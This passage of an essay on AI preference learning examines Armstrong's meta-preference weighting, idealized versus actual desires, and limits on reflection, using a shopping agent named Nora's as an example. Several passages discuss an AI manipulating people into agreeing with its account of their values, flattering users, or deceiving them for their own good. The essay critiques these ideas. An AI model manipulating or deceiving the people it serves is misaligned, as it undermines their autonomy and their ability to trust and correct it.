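Meta-preferences also help an AI decide which actions are mistakes, because it can't tell from behavior alone. *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists procrastination among the human failings that are hard to model as a true preference plus random noise. A man who puts off his tax return every evening does so predictably, so the delay isn't random noise. Whether he is failing to do what he wants or enjoying his evenings depends largely on what he thinks of the delay.

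Meta-preferences shouldn't always override other preferences, though, because people also have opinions about their meta-preferences. The smoker may suspect that his disapproval comes from his mother's nagging, and wish he could enjoy a cigarette in peace. If the higher-level opinion always prevailed, this wish would override the disapproval, at least until he formed a view about the wish. One forum commenter asks why an AI shouldn't keep moving to higher levels, for example by showing a person that their views depend on which philosopher they met first, then seeing what they think of that. But each level takes more explaining than the last, so the AI would soon be leading people through the long reflection that Armstrong's short questions are meant to avoid. People also have few firm opinions at those levels, so their vaguest views would override all the others.

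### Changing the weights

In Armstrong's scheme, meta-preferences change the weights of the preferences below them. He set out an early version in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, a 2018 post. If a preference has weight *w*, its adjusted weight is

*w*′ = max(0, *w* + *e*₁*m*₁ + *e*₂*m*₂ + …),

where each *m* is the weight of a meta-preference, and each *e* runs from −1 if the meta-preference fully opposes the preference to 1 if it fully supports it. If the smoker's craving has a weight of 8 and his disapproval a weight of 5, the craving falls to 3. If the disapproval had a weight of 10, the craving would fall to 0.

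The weight given to a preference doesn't go below zero because rejecting a desire is different from having the opposite one. Armstrong distinguishes between wanting to be thin, wanting to be fat and wanting not to care about one's body weight. Wanting not to care can cancel a wish to be thin, but it shouldn't lead the AI to make the person fat.

He is more reluctant to cancel identity preferences, which he combines with a smooth minimum. An AI can give one of these preferences less influence by shifting the starting point of that preference's scale until it is seldom the least satisfied. The preference still matters if it is very poorly satisfied.

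The 2019 agenda adds an order to the meta-preferences, and each may refer only to preferences below it. The AI starts at the top and works down. If the smoker's wish to enjoy his cigarettes in peace has a weight of 2, it reduces his disapproval from 5 to 3, and the disapproval then reduces his craving from 8 to 5. A higher place in the order gives a meta-preference no extra force. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behavior need not override a strong love for a particular person. Meta-preferences near the top are usually weak and so change little, and this largely deals with the regress.

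### Averaging over every order

Some meta-preferences have no natural order. A patient might believe with a weight of 6 that she should trust doctors over her instincts, and with a weight of 4 that she should trust her instincts over experts. Each belief counts against the other. In such cases, the method in the 2018 post puts the values in some order. The first keeps its full weight, and each later value is adjusted only by those before it, using their adjusted weights. The AI does this for every possible order and averages the results.

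| Order | Trust doctors | Trust instincts |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors first | 6 | max(0, 4 − 6) = 0 |
| Instincts first | 6 − 4 = 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

A commenter on the post suggested an endless stack of levels instead, each adjusting the one below, with the AI using whatever weights the stack settles on. The commenter recognized that the weights might never settle. If both of the patient's beliefs had a weight of 5, each would cancel the other, then both would return to 5 because nothing opposed them, and the cycle would repeat forever. Averaging over orders gives each belief a weight of 2.5.

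Averaging also limits how far two values can inflate each other. If each starts with a weight of 3 and fully supports the other, the endless stack would raise both weights to 6, then 9, then 12, without limit, but averaging stops at 4.5.

Armstrong told readers they could skip this mathematics because "there is no real insight here", which is fair. The average is a convention that guarantees an answer. Nothing about the patient makes the two orders equally good, and we learn nothing new about what she believes by averaging.

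### The robot's opinion of its own preferences

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the reweighting rules to the robot that sorts red rubes and blue bleggs from a conveyor belt. The robot has one meta-preference that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other, and another that only preferences involving the bins should matter.

The weights in the table are invented but follow the pattern of the example. The robot cares less about bleggs than about rubes by a fixed amount, here 2, except that moving along the belt matters equally for both. The bins-only meta-preference has a weight of 1.5, and the mirroring one has a weight of 0.8.

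| What the robot prefers | Rubes, before | Bleggs, before | Rubes, after | Bleggs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin to wrong bin | 12 | 10 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Right bin to floor | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Floor to wrong bin | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Floor to belt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any place on the belt to the next one along | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bins-only meta-preference removes both preferences about the belt, since each has a weight of only 1. This also eliminates the strange result in which some bleggs on the belt counted as a benefit. The mirroring meta-preference moves each weight in the remaining pairs 0.8 closer to the pair's midpoint, which leaves a gap of 0.4. A mirroring meta-preference with a weight of 1 or more would have closed the gap.

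When the AI runs energy minimization again, moving a rube from the floor to the right bin is worth 5.52 instead of 6, and moving a blegg is worth 5.29 instead of 4.83. The robot's preferences are now nearly symmetric, as it mostly wanted them to be.

Armstrong admits that the removal of the belt preferences may look surprising. The robot loses 4 in utility when a blegg travels the belt's four squares and out of the room, yet a meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 removes the whole loss, because it acts separately on each step and each step has a weight of 1. If the robot had instead had a single preference with a weight of 4 for keeping bleggs in the room, the meta-preference would only have reduced that weight to 2.5. The effect of a meta-preference therefore depends on how the AI divides up what someone cares about. If a father has fifty small preferences about his garden, a mild wish to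 be less attached to things could remove all of them, though the same wish would barely weaken one large preference for having a garden.

### Opinions about the method

The robot can also have opinions about how the AI combines the robot's preferences. Since its answers vary with the wording of the questions, it might want the AI to trust a preference less when its answers about that preference vary more. The AI could then subtract the standard deviation of those answers from the preference's weight before combining the preferences. Armstrong has the AI compute one utility function this way and another by the default method, then mix them. If the robot's opinion has a weight of 1 and the default a weight of 3, the mix is one part adjusted utility function to three parts default.

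Somebody has to choose the default's weight, and that choice determines how much anyone's opinion of the method can matter. Armstrong thinks overriding people in this way may be unavoidable, because most people have never considered how to combine preferences, but he wants designers to notice when they are doing it.

The default method also weighs people's opinions about the method itself, including opinions that reject it. If a woman thinks that weighing feelings against one another is a terrible way to make decisions, the AI will weigh that opinion against her others. She may find this unfair, but the AI needs some method before it can act on anybody's opinion about methods. Armstrong would let people determine more of the process if someone found a procedure that always reached a result and didn't strengthen some preferences through feedback. He also suspects that the few people with strong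 views about the method mostly hold them because they favor a particular value. For instance, a man whose oldest preferences are all about money might argue that old preferences deserve extra weight.

### "My values should be simple"

A wish for simple values is itself simple, so if it adds weight to every simple preference, it adds weight to itself and can then add more. A wish for complex values is also simple, so it would weaken itself. Armstrong's ordering prevents both problems, because no meta-preference can change its own weight. He also lets such wishes affect only how the utility function is built, so someone can ask the AI to give simple preferences extra weight but can't require the finished function to be simple.

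*Synthesising divergent preferences* works through a case from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds that contain different people. A person leans vaguely toward total utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their total well-being. They also have some egalitarian leanings, know many examples of good and bad situations from history and fiction, and like simple models. The AI predicts how they would respond to an argument whose premise is that adding people with good lives, without making anyone else worse off, doesn't make a world worse. The argument leads to the conclusion that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller and very happy one. This person would accept the logic but find the conclusion repellent.

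A person determined to have simple values would have to accept the conclusion or give up total utilitarianism. The synthesis instead uses the person's preference for simplicity to increase the weight of total utilitarianism, in proportion to that theory's share of their theoretical views. If total utilitarianism has a weight of 4, egalitarianism 2 and simplicity 3, total utilitarianism gains 3 × 4/6 = 2 and rises to 6. Egalitarianism and the examples keep their weights, and the AI looks for worlds that do well on all three. The post acknowledges that the result depends on which arguments the AI imagines the person hearing and when it treats their preferences as fixed.

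The post argues for keeping weak preferences on the grounds that they make little difference to most decisions, while most AI catastrophes involve utility functions that are too simple. One commenter replies that a thousand weak preferences can also be dangerous. If a mistake in defining just one of them makes paperclips enormously valuable, the AI will fill the world with paperclips, and a slight preference that beetles survive will only save a few in a small box. A response to the commenter accepts that combining preferences with a smooth minimum would be safer than using a sum, and holds that keeping every preference is necessary but not sufficient. The commenter has the stronger argument, since each preference the AI keeps is another that it can get wrong.

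The compromise also doesn't work for people whose wish is all or nothing. Armstrong has the impression that some people strongly prefer pure total utilitarianism to a mixture containing 0.01% of something else, so moving most of the way toward simplicity would not satisfy them. He listed this as an unsolved problem in 2018. The later rule against wishes about the finished function avoids the problem by overriding what these people want.

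### Long theories and extrapolated selves

Many meta-preferences are conditional. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives the examples of wanting to abandon a cause if it leads to disasters, and wanting to hold a belief despite strong evidence against it unless most of one's social group turns against it. A more awkward example is wanting to accept a philosophical position if somebody presents a very convincing argument for it. Nora would probably agree to that if asked a short question. Her agent could then treat her answer as permission to use whatever a very long argument would lead her to believe, which would remove the limit on long arguments.

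Armstrong's agenda therefore counts a conditional meta-preference only if a small amount of information, unlikely to manipulate the person, can satisfy the condition. It gives more weight to those that fit a consistent account of who the person is or wants to be. He adds that a wish to believe convincing theories might cancel out, since many different theories can sound convincing. But that would happen only if the theories were evenly balanced. If 60 of the 100 theories that could persuade Nora favored eating meat and 40 opposed it, the wish would still move her toward eating meat, just because philosophers had happened to write more theories on that side. The protection comes instead from the restriction on long arguments, which also means that the agent partly ignores a sincere wish to be open to persuasion.

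Someone might also want whatever preferences CEV would give them. Armstrong treats this wish as another present meta-preference, weighted like any other, and otherwise has the AI disregard what the extrapolated person would want. A weak wish moves the synthesis slightly toward the AI's best guess about the extrapolation, while a very strong one with little opposing it effectively turns the synthesis into an extrapolation. According to the 2018 post, giving more weight to philosophy or CEV makes the result more coherent but increases the risk of losing key parts of human values.

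This fits badly with the rule about long theories. The agenda restricts the wish to believe what a long argument would show but admits the wish to value what a long extrapolation would produce, though the two wishes are nearly the same. Armstrong could restrict both, but he would then overrule some people's most considered view of themselves. If he admits both, his proposal doesn't protect people from the dangers of the reflective endpoint when they ask for that endpoint.

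### "No machine will tell me what I want"

Nora's agent might eventually show her its utility function, and she might reject it simply because a machine produced it. Armstrong thinks almost everyone has some preference of this kind. No synthesis can fully satisfy it, because the objection applies to any result. He compares it to caring about how one wins a game as well as whether one wins, since the person may object only to having the result imposed.

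The 2018 post suggests checking whether Nora's objection varies with the result. If she would object equally to every possible result, the agent can ignore the objection, because no choice would reduce it. If she would object less to some results, the agent can weigh this against her other preferences. The check can also help the agent tell whether she may be objecting because it got her values wrong. If she would object just as much to a utility function with all her values reversed, her refusal is no evidence of an error. If she objects much more to one result than to another, the agent should look for its mistake.

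People may also want to agree with the AI's account of their values. A man's concern for his career might have a weight of either 0 or 10 in a few years, with equal probability. If the AI uses the average of 5, he will disagree with it in either case. If he wants to agree with it, the AI can satisfy that wish by manipulating him until the weight is 5. Armstrong notes that the man might find this dubious.

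The agenda proposes involving people in building the synthesis, perhaps by refining a first version with them. It then suggests that designers might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person into accepting the result if it is safe enough. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't let people change the synthesis when they think it is wrong, since they would learn from the consequences. The commenter added that people would trust the AI much less if they discovered the manipulation. The objection seems right. Armstrong put great effort into designing learning processes that an AI can't influence, and an AI allowed to create agreement could hide its own errors. Involving people from the start reduces their resistance without allowing the AI to manipulate them.

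### People with poor meta-preferences

Wei Dai raised a different worry about an outline of the scheme that Armstrong published before the agenda. The scheme uses each person's own meta-preferences to settle their final preferences. Dai would worry less if the person were someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, but many people's meta-preferences seemed terrible to him. For example, a man may feel sympathy for every foreigner he meets and still believe he ought to harden himself against them. Reweighting his preferences to fit that belief would make his values worse.

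Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give the preferences more weight than the meta-preferences. This helps the man who feels sympathy, but it would harm someone who has cruel impulses and sincerely wants to be rid of them. No single weighting suits both people, so the designers would have to use their own values to judge whose meta-preferences are terrible. The scheme was supposed to minimize the influence of the designers' values.

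Armstrong also said he was working on how to avoid meta-preferences that are confident but ignorant, and some of these are easier to handle. *Models of preferences in distant situations* describes a rich person who says that, if poor, they would ask their personal accountant how much to save. An AI can discount this because poor people don't have personal accountants. The sorting robot is a subtler case, because it wrongly expects to keep caring equally about its own success and another robot's. If it has a strong meta-preference for using its later judgments, the AI follows that meta-preference but corrects the robot's prediction of those judgments. Neither correction would help the man who wants to harden himself, unless his wish depends on a false belief about foreigners.

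Dai's second question was about people who work out their values by doing philosophy. If MacAskill's most important meta-preference is to follow good philosophical reasoning wherever it leads, an AI can't apply it without knowing what good philosophical reasoning is. Learning his meta-preferences would then mean learning metaphilosophy, an account of how philosophy works and what makes it succeed. Armstrong answered that an AI could simulate MacAskill until he was satisfied that he had found a good account, or look for a description he would accept. But Armstrong expected his own system to produce something less impressive, which he considered adequate. MacAskill would recognize the result as understandable and somewhat ad hoc, and its parts wouldn't fit together as he would like.

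An inconsistent result would probably be adequate for most people, but by Armstrong's own standard it may not be adequate for a philosopher. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* requires respect for strong meta-values as well as strong values, and suggests defining philosophers as people who care unusually strongly about consistency, simplicity and logic. A result that doesn't fit together neglects what they care about most. Armstrong could strengthen the meta-preference until the result did fit together, but the AI would then need to do the philosophy after all. Dai has continued to press the question. The interview in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* discusses whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI with crucial questions about the long-run future.

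### Nora's wish for consistency

Nora is not a philosopher, and her wish for consistency is mild. Suppose her liking for meat has a weight of 6, her concern for animals 5 and her wish for consistency 1. Her wish for consistency can then justify lowering either of the other weights by at most 1. If both values have diminishing returns, as in the earlier square-root example, she starts with about four meat dinners a week. Lowering the weight of her concern for animals to 4 gives her nearly five, and lowering the weight of her liking for meat to 5 gives her three or four.

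The wish acts only once, with the weight she gives it now, so it can't build on its own effects and push her to an extreme, as it could in the earlier example of unlimited reflection. But without diminishing returns, a slightly stronger wish could still switch her from eating meat every night to eating none at all.

The agent could decide which value to give less weight by asking Nora whether, if she had to choose, she would rather stop eating meat or stop caring about animals. She may well find the second option repellent, even though she enjoys meat more than she worries about hens. If so, the agent would subtract the 1 from her liking for meat and plan three or four meat dinners a week. She would still enjoy meat and dislike what it does to animals, but she had only mildly wanted that to change.

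## Correcting some errors and leaving the rest

Nora's agent arrived at three or four meat dinners a week by weighing her values against one another. It has corrected only her mistake about the eggs, although it has plenty of other information that she lacks. Nora's diet under partial idealization depends heavily on which corrections the agent's designers allow.

### Six corrections to Nora's shopping

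An idealization can remove false beliefs, add facts, add vivid experience of those facts, fix faulty reasoning, remove inconsistency, or change basic desires (what a person wants for its own sake).

| Correction | How it might change Nora | What the agent would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a false belief | She learns that her hens live indoors | Eggs from outdoor hens |
| Adding a fact | She learns that hatcheries supplying outdoor farms also commonly kill male chicks | Fewer eggs of any kind |
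| Adding vivid experience | She spends a day in a slaughterhouse | Meat for about two dinners a week |
| Fixing reasoning | She stops thinking that one purchase can't affect how many chickens die | Less chicken |
| Removing inconsistency | She gives up either meat or her concern for animals | No meat, or meat every night |
| Changing basic desires | She comes to care about insects as much as dogs | Whatever kills the fewest insects |

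Nora could reason badly about chickens even if she had all the facts. Suppose she knows that the shop orders a case of 20 whenever it has sold 20, and concludes that buying one makes no difference. But her purchase has a 1 in 20 chance of triggering an order for 20, so on average each chicken she buys leads the shop to order one more.

The slaughterhouse result uses the earlier square-root scores. Nora's liking for meat and her concern for animals each start with a weight of 5, and the visit raises her concern to 8. A superb roast might instead raise her liking for meat to 8, and the agent would then serve meat about five times a week. Neither experience would teach her anything false. Designers who put vivid experience on the list therefore have to choose which experiences to include, and that choice can matter more than whether to include any.

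In a personal note on value change, Brewer draws similar distinctions between learning new facts about the world, realizing that one was confused about what a valued thing includes, and changing the values themselves. Brewer could endorse better information and perhaps better reasoning, but hesitates at the thought of waving a wand to become the person Brewer would be after a change in values.

### What a fully informed Nora would want

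Full-information theories of a person's good correct every gap and mistake in the person's knowledge. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces them to John Stuart Mill's test, on which one thing is better for you than another if you would prefer it when fully acquainted with both. Richard Brandt's 1979 version relies on the desires that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986, Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you are. A fully informed Nora would not need honest labels on eggs, since she would know where every egg came from, but she would want the actual Nora to have them.

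These theories concern what is good for someone, and a designer doesn't have to accept any of them to have an AI serve informed preferences. But the AI would still have to work out what a fully informed person would want, and several philosophers doubt that this idea makes sense.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable. In one of his examples, your ideal self has to compare all the first kisses you might have. It would need to know what each is like, but after one of them the others could no longer be first kisses.

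David Velleman objects to Brandt that what people want can depend on how they take in the facts. Nora could learn about a slaughterhouse from a table of figures, a film or a novel, and each might affect her differently even if all three conveyed the same facts. If so, knowing "all the facts" doesn't determine what she would want, just as a true description of the cricket bar didn't.

Connie Rosati raised two further objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. One is that people may not care what their ideal selves want. For example, an ideal adviser needs empathy to understand how much it hurts friends to have all their faults pointed out. A person without empathy may be as unmoved by this adviser as someone who hates chocolate would be by an imaginary self who loves it.

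Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Fully appreciating a life of sympathy or a life of indifference, unlike choosing between ice creams, may require being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is puzzling, but not that it is impossible, and that whether ordinary people would care what the adviser wanted is an empirical question.

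He also observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require knowing everything about one's options, not to a theory based on what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. This seems right, and it favors partial idealization. The agent can tell Nora about one farm without having to imagine someone who has lived both as a butcher and as a lifelong vegetarian.

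### Conditions the actual person accepts

Rosati's requirement, which she calls two-tier internalism, gives the actual person a say in how they are idealized. Something can be good for you only if you would care about it under certain improved conditions, and only if you would care about the results of those conditions in ordinary good circumstances. Norlin describes the ordinary good circumstances as being free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

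Nora's agent could apply this test to each correction in the table. On a calm afternoon, Nora would probably accept that her choices should reflect where her hens live. She might reject the day in the slaughterhouse because she expects it to overwhelm her judgment. She would very likely reject a change to her basic desires, because she doesn't want to care about insects as much as she does about dogs.

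This puts the boundary where Nora would put it, which makes it less arbitrary to her. However, she has to be calm and informed before her opinion counts, so some idealization happens without her consent. If she says she would rather not know what happens to male chicks, the agent has to decide whether she should know it when she makes the decision.

### Keeping to actual desires

Some philosophers think a theory of well-being can do without idealization. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that people are well off to the extent that they get what they actually desire. He rejects two common reasons for appealing instead to the desires people would have if they were better informed: that desires based on false beliefs seem irrelevant to well-being, and that people may lack a desire only because they lack a true belief.

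The first reason is much weaker if we separate ends from means. Chris Heathwood describes wanting to turn on a CD player only in order to hear the Pixies. Turning it on is no benefit if no music comes out, because only the desire for the music counts. If Nora wants her usual eggs only because she wants to spare hens, the mislabeled ones give her nothing she wants for its own sake. So the agent can justify switching brands by her actual desires, without asking what an improved Nora would want.

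Many philosophers still think defective desires defeat any theory based on people's actual desires. According to Heathwood, Robert Adams considers them "the gravest disadvantage of the theory" and James Griffin finds the objection overwhelming. Heathwood answers that satisfying an ill-informed desire can be good in itself but bad overall. If Nora eats a dessert without knowing it will make her ill, she gets what she wanted but then spends two days in a state she very much doesn't want.

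Missing desires are harder to deal with. Sobel imagines someone who would love pineapple but has never tasted it and doesn't want any. Eden Lin (2019) proposes judging an option by the attitudes the person would have if they got it. Pineapple then counts as good for this person because they would like it while eating it, and no idealized self is needed.

This is plausible as a theory of well-being, but it would be dangerous as an instruction to an AI. An agent could follow the instruction by persuading Nora to love the cheapest food in the shop, since she would then love what it bought her. Designers would have to add a rule about which changes in attitude the agent may cause, and this rule would serve much of the purpose that idealization serves in other theories.

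Theories based on actual desires suggest a clear boundary, which is to correct people about means and leave their ends alone. But it is hard to find out which desires are ends. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't tell from people's behavior, and Nora may not know herself.

### Enoch's question

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that attitudes ground value should idealize them at all. We replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and there would be nothing to fix. Likewise, if Nora's attitudes determine what is good for her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them first. Idealizing makes sense if her attitudes are evidence of an independent truth about what is good for her, but these philosophers deny that there is such a truth.

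*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives one reason to idealize. If disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken, and moral reflection would be pointless. Enoch accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that idealized attitudes give more believable answers than actual ones. But he thinks a theory needs another reason to idealize, because otherwise the idealizing is just an adjustment to get the desired results. Sobel notes that Enoch exempts philosophers who openly want to revise the ordinary idea of value, and that many prominent idealizers belong to this group.

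Sobel's main reply is that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't fully a desire for that thing. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavors and change the order of tasting, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They only need to make sure the person is reacting to the ice cream itself, which they can do without a prior opinion about which flavor should win.

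Sobel also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch thinks a person's good has to connect with the person as they are, which seems to favor their actual desires. Sobel answers that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and nobody thinks this gives the visitors preferences that aren't their own. Enoch disputed Sobel's defense in a further reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

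Sobel's answer is convincing for some corrections. It supports giving Nora an accurate idea of the chicken, including what eating it and producing it are like. It doesn't support making her values consistent, since she can see her options clearly and still have conflicting feelings about them. It supports making her more compassionate only if some facts are impossible to grasp without compassion, as Rosati's example suggests. Other philosophers have required less correction. Sobel reports that Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs, and that David Lewis required accurate imagination but not complete knowledge.

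A designer can also avoid Enoch's question, which is aimed at people who think that informed attitudes make things good. A designer who thinks Nora's informed choices are just the best available evidence of what is good for her can improve them for the same reason that people replace watch batteries, which is to get a more accurate reading. Dorsey similarly argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how different its roles can be.

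### The argument for all or nothing

These disagreements suggest an argument against correcting only some defects in people's desires. We correct actual desires because they have defects. Ignorance, poor imagination, bad reasoning and inconsistency are all defects, and there is no principled reason why some should discredit a desire while others don't. So an AI should either remove every defect or accept people's desires as they are.

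The weakest step is the claim that no principled distinction exists between errors to correct and errors to leave. Nora's false belief about the hens makes her fail by her own standards, because she pays for something she doesn't get. Her conflict over meat involves no such failure. It is a defect only if she minds it, which she does slightly, or if it leads her to waste money. Keeping to a person's actual ends and requiring an accurate picture of her options are both principled rules, and both would correct Nora's belief about the hens.

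But the two rules disagree about pineapple, and even more about vivid experience. Sobel would want Nora to appreciate fully what happens in a slaughterhouse. On a theory that only corrects means, visiting one is relevant if it informs her about something she already cares about, but not if it gives her a new aversion. A visit would probably do both. So a designer may have good reasons for several different lines and still have to choose between them.

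The argument also depends on "idealize fully" being a definite instruction, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would have this effect has to decide whether full idealization includes reading it. The facts don't settle this, because the dispute is over whether readers learn something from the novel or are corrupted by it, and everyone who has read it will say they learned something.

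Carlsmith considers three ways to choose an idealization. The first is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks. Complete information seems the most promising, but it doesn't determine how much weight someone should give to a simple principle that conflicts with a strong intuition. The second is to use the procedure the person actually favors, but people can be undecided or mistaken about procedures. The third is to use the procedure they would favor if idealized, which is circular.

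Carlsmith concludes that people must decide for themselves how much authority to give their hypothetical selves. They can treat these selves as advisers, trust some more than others, and reject one even if every reasonable procedure leads to it. He trusts an imaginary version of himself who can travel anywhere and watch patiently but is not much smarter than he is. As the imagined version becomes more powerful and harder to understand, he grows less sure that it speaks for him.

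This is the best reply to the all-or-nothing argument, since it shows that full idealization involves the same kind of choice as partial idealization. It doesn't show that the choice should favor present preferences, and Carlsmith allows that many idealized selves may agree on a lot. Nora could decide to trust a version of herself that knew everything. But she hasn't, so if the agent acts without asking her, it relies on its designers' choice.

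Someone might reply that aiming for full idealization has no downside. If different procedures all lead to the same values, people who ignore those values miss something important, and if the procedures lead to different values, no result is better than any other. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that this makes sense only for people who are unsure what they value, because people with firm convictions could give up something worth fighting for and get the result of a fairly arbitrary process instead. On this view, Nora has more to lose from a procedure that might end her concern for animals than from one that might settle her opinion of crickets.

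### Purified preferences

Economists often handle inconsistent choices by "purifying" preferences, which means estimating what someone would choose without errors of information, attention, reasoning or self-control. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is a cautious version that sets aside choices made in confusing situations.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that psychological errors hide. They find no good psychological evidence for this agent. They discuss a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. Even with unlimited attention, memory and self-control, this customer could still feel more drawn to the cake when it was at the front. This isn't an error of reasoning, so removing errors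 needn't reveal a single true preference between cake and fruit.

Nora might likewise pick whichever of chicken and lentils comes first on the agent's menu, without having any false beliefs about either dish.

This criticism is strong against anyone who expects purification to produce a complete and consistent ranking. It is much weaker against a short list of corrections, because the agent can tell Nora where her eggs come from without assuming that she has a settled view about everything else. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories based on actual, informed and ideal preferences. It gives a qualified defense of theories based on informed preferences, while accepting that they face significant conceptual and practical problems.

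### A list of corrections fixed in advance

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, would choose the corrections without consulting each person's preferences. They argue that developers should train AI to meet a floor of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and should adapt it to different people's values only within those limits. They distinguish what people aspire to from what their immediate reactions reward. For example, users say they want honest AI but tend to reward answers that agree with them, so an AI trained on their approval learns to flatter.

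Their way of drawing the line also responds to the charge of arbitrariness, because each requirement can be checked against something outside people's preferences. Facts can show that a belief is false, and results can show that a plan has failed. No such test can settle how much Nora should care about animals, so they would leave trade-offs of this kind to her. They think CEV already relies on part of the floor, since nobody can work out what people would want if they "knew more" without an accurate account of the facts. But they would not let even humanity's extrapolated wishes override the requirements.

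The line is clear for Nora's eggs but less clear for some of the cases that worry Kazeev and Phan most. They want the floor to stop an AI from endorsing harmful practices, such as hitting children as discipline, where they are popular. They say this is still lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate AI would tell parents about the damage hitting does to children's development. But Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine what counts as success, so a parent who cared only about obedience might get competent, honest and lawful advice on how to hit a child. They could rule this out by adding a requirement about harm, but then they would be correcting people's ends as well as their beliefs.

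Kazeev and Phan's requirement of honesty also limits how an AI may correct someone. They warn that an AI judged only by results would learn to deceive people for their own good, for instance by exaggerating how well a treatment works so that patients keep taking it. Nora's agent might find that overstating the health benefits of lentils gets her to eat less meat, as she half wants to. Kazeev and Phan would forbid this even if it worked. They also count strategically incomplete answers as dishonest, which is a good reason for the agent not to switch her eggs without telling her, just to avoid an awkward conversation. It should tell her that the hens live indoors and offer her another brand.

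## Limiting reflection by time, steps or distance

Once Nora learns that her hens live indoors, she may start to wonder about dairy cows, and then about whether she should buy anything from a farm. A list of permitted corrections specifies what the agent may tell her, but not how far it should follow her later thoughts. A designer who wants the agent to serve some, but not all, of that thinking can set a reflection budget. This is a limit set in advance on how long reflection may last, how many revisions it may include, how far it may take someone from their starting values, or what may influence them on the way. Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals are the smallest such budget, since each allows one short question and no follow-up.

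### What each kind of limit misses

A time limit is easy to state, and it protects against slow drift. If the agent serves what Nora would want after a month of reading, it can ignore how her values might change over the following decades. But time is a poor measure of thinking. A simulated Nora who ran a thousand times faster than her brain would fit about 83 years of thought into the month. A short limit also doesn't rule out fast changes, since a good salesman can change someone's mind in 15 minutes.

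Counting revisions instead of days removes the problem of speed. In the earlier example, each round of reflection doubles the distance between Nora's priority for animals and 0.5. A limit of three rounds takes her from 0.51 to 0.58, or from 0.49 to 0.42. Without the limit she would end at 1 or 0, so the limit makes it matter far less whether she happened to have a good lunch. This works only because her first revisions are small. Somebody who loses their religion in one afternoon may have made a single revision, which a limit on the number of revisions would allow.

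A distance limit could rule out that afternoon's change, but designers would need a way to measure distance. Suppose Nora's liking for meat has a weight of 6 and her attachment to her grandmother's recipes a weight of 1. In one course of reflection, her liking for meat falls to 4. In another, she stops caring about the recipes. The first course takes her twice as far as the second if distance is the total change in weight, but the second takes her three times as far if distance is the largest share of its weight that any value loses. Designers could instead count how many of her dinners would change, but in an earlier example, a shift in weights from 0.51 to 0.49 changed all of them. Yudkowsky's measure, how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, needs no weights but depends on who does the explaining.

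A distance limit restricts improvement as much as corruption, because a limit that kept a kind person from becoming cruel would also keep a cruel person from becoming very kind.

Designers can also limit the kinds of influence allowed on a person. They might allow true information and conversation, and forbid flattery, threats and drugs. This protects against quick manipulation while still letting people's preferences change a lot by honest means. But an agent that may show Nora only true stories can still choose which ones she sees. A week of stories about slaughterhouses would probably affect her differently from a week of stories about struggling farmers.

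### Armstrong's permitted futures

Armstrong's 2018 post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* combines a limit on influence with a soft limit on time. He uses these limits mainly to fill gaps in people's values. His example is a man who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Liposuction, which Armstrong assumes to be costless, would let him have both, but the man has never thought about it. His wish to avoid liposuction therefore has a weight of zero, although he might feel strongly about it after reflection.

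The AI considers many possible futures and predicts how much weight the man would give this wish in each. It leaves out futures in which he never forms an opinion or in which the AI has unduly influenced it. None of the remaining futures has to happen. Within each one, later days count for less than earlier ones, and the AI then averages across the futures, weighted by their probability. This discounting limits reflection gradually instead of ending it at a set time. If each day counted for 1% less than the day before, the first 100 days would make up about 63% of the total and the first year about 97%.

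The same method can revise values the man already has. Suppose he thinks eating pigs is fine and surgery defiles the body, both because humans have souls and pigs don't. The AI can predict what he would do if he lost that belief. He might give up pork, drop his objection to surgery, or keep both views and call them natural. The AI can also test whether he wants to be slim for its own sake by considering a case where he gets slim but no happier or healthier.

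Armstrong would also have the AI give less weight to slimness if it predicts that the man will soon find dieting unpleasant and make peace with his weaknesses. This is harder to accept, because a man who expects to give up may want an AI to help him persist, and the method would treat his predicted failure as a change in what he wants.

Everything depends on which futures the AI may include. Armstrong calls this definition vitally important and leaves it open.

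### When the order of arguments decides the result

The liposuction example shows why the definition matters. Armstrong supposes that the man will oppose the operation if the first description he hears uses the words "lazy people can cheat by" and favor it if that description uses "efficient people can optimise by". Friends and newspapers use both kinds of language, so a rule against undue influence from the AI excludes neither.

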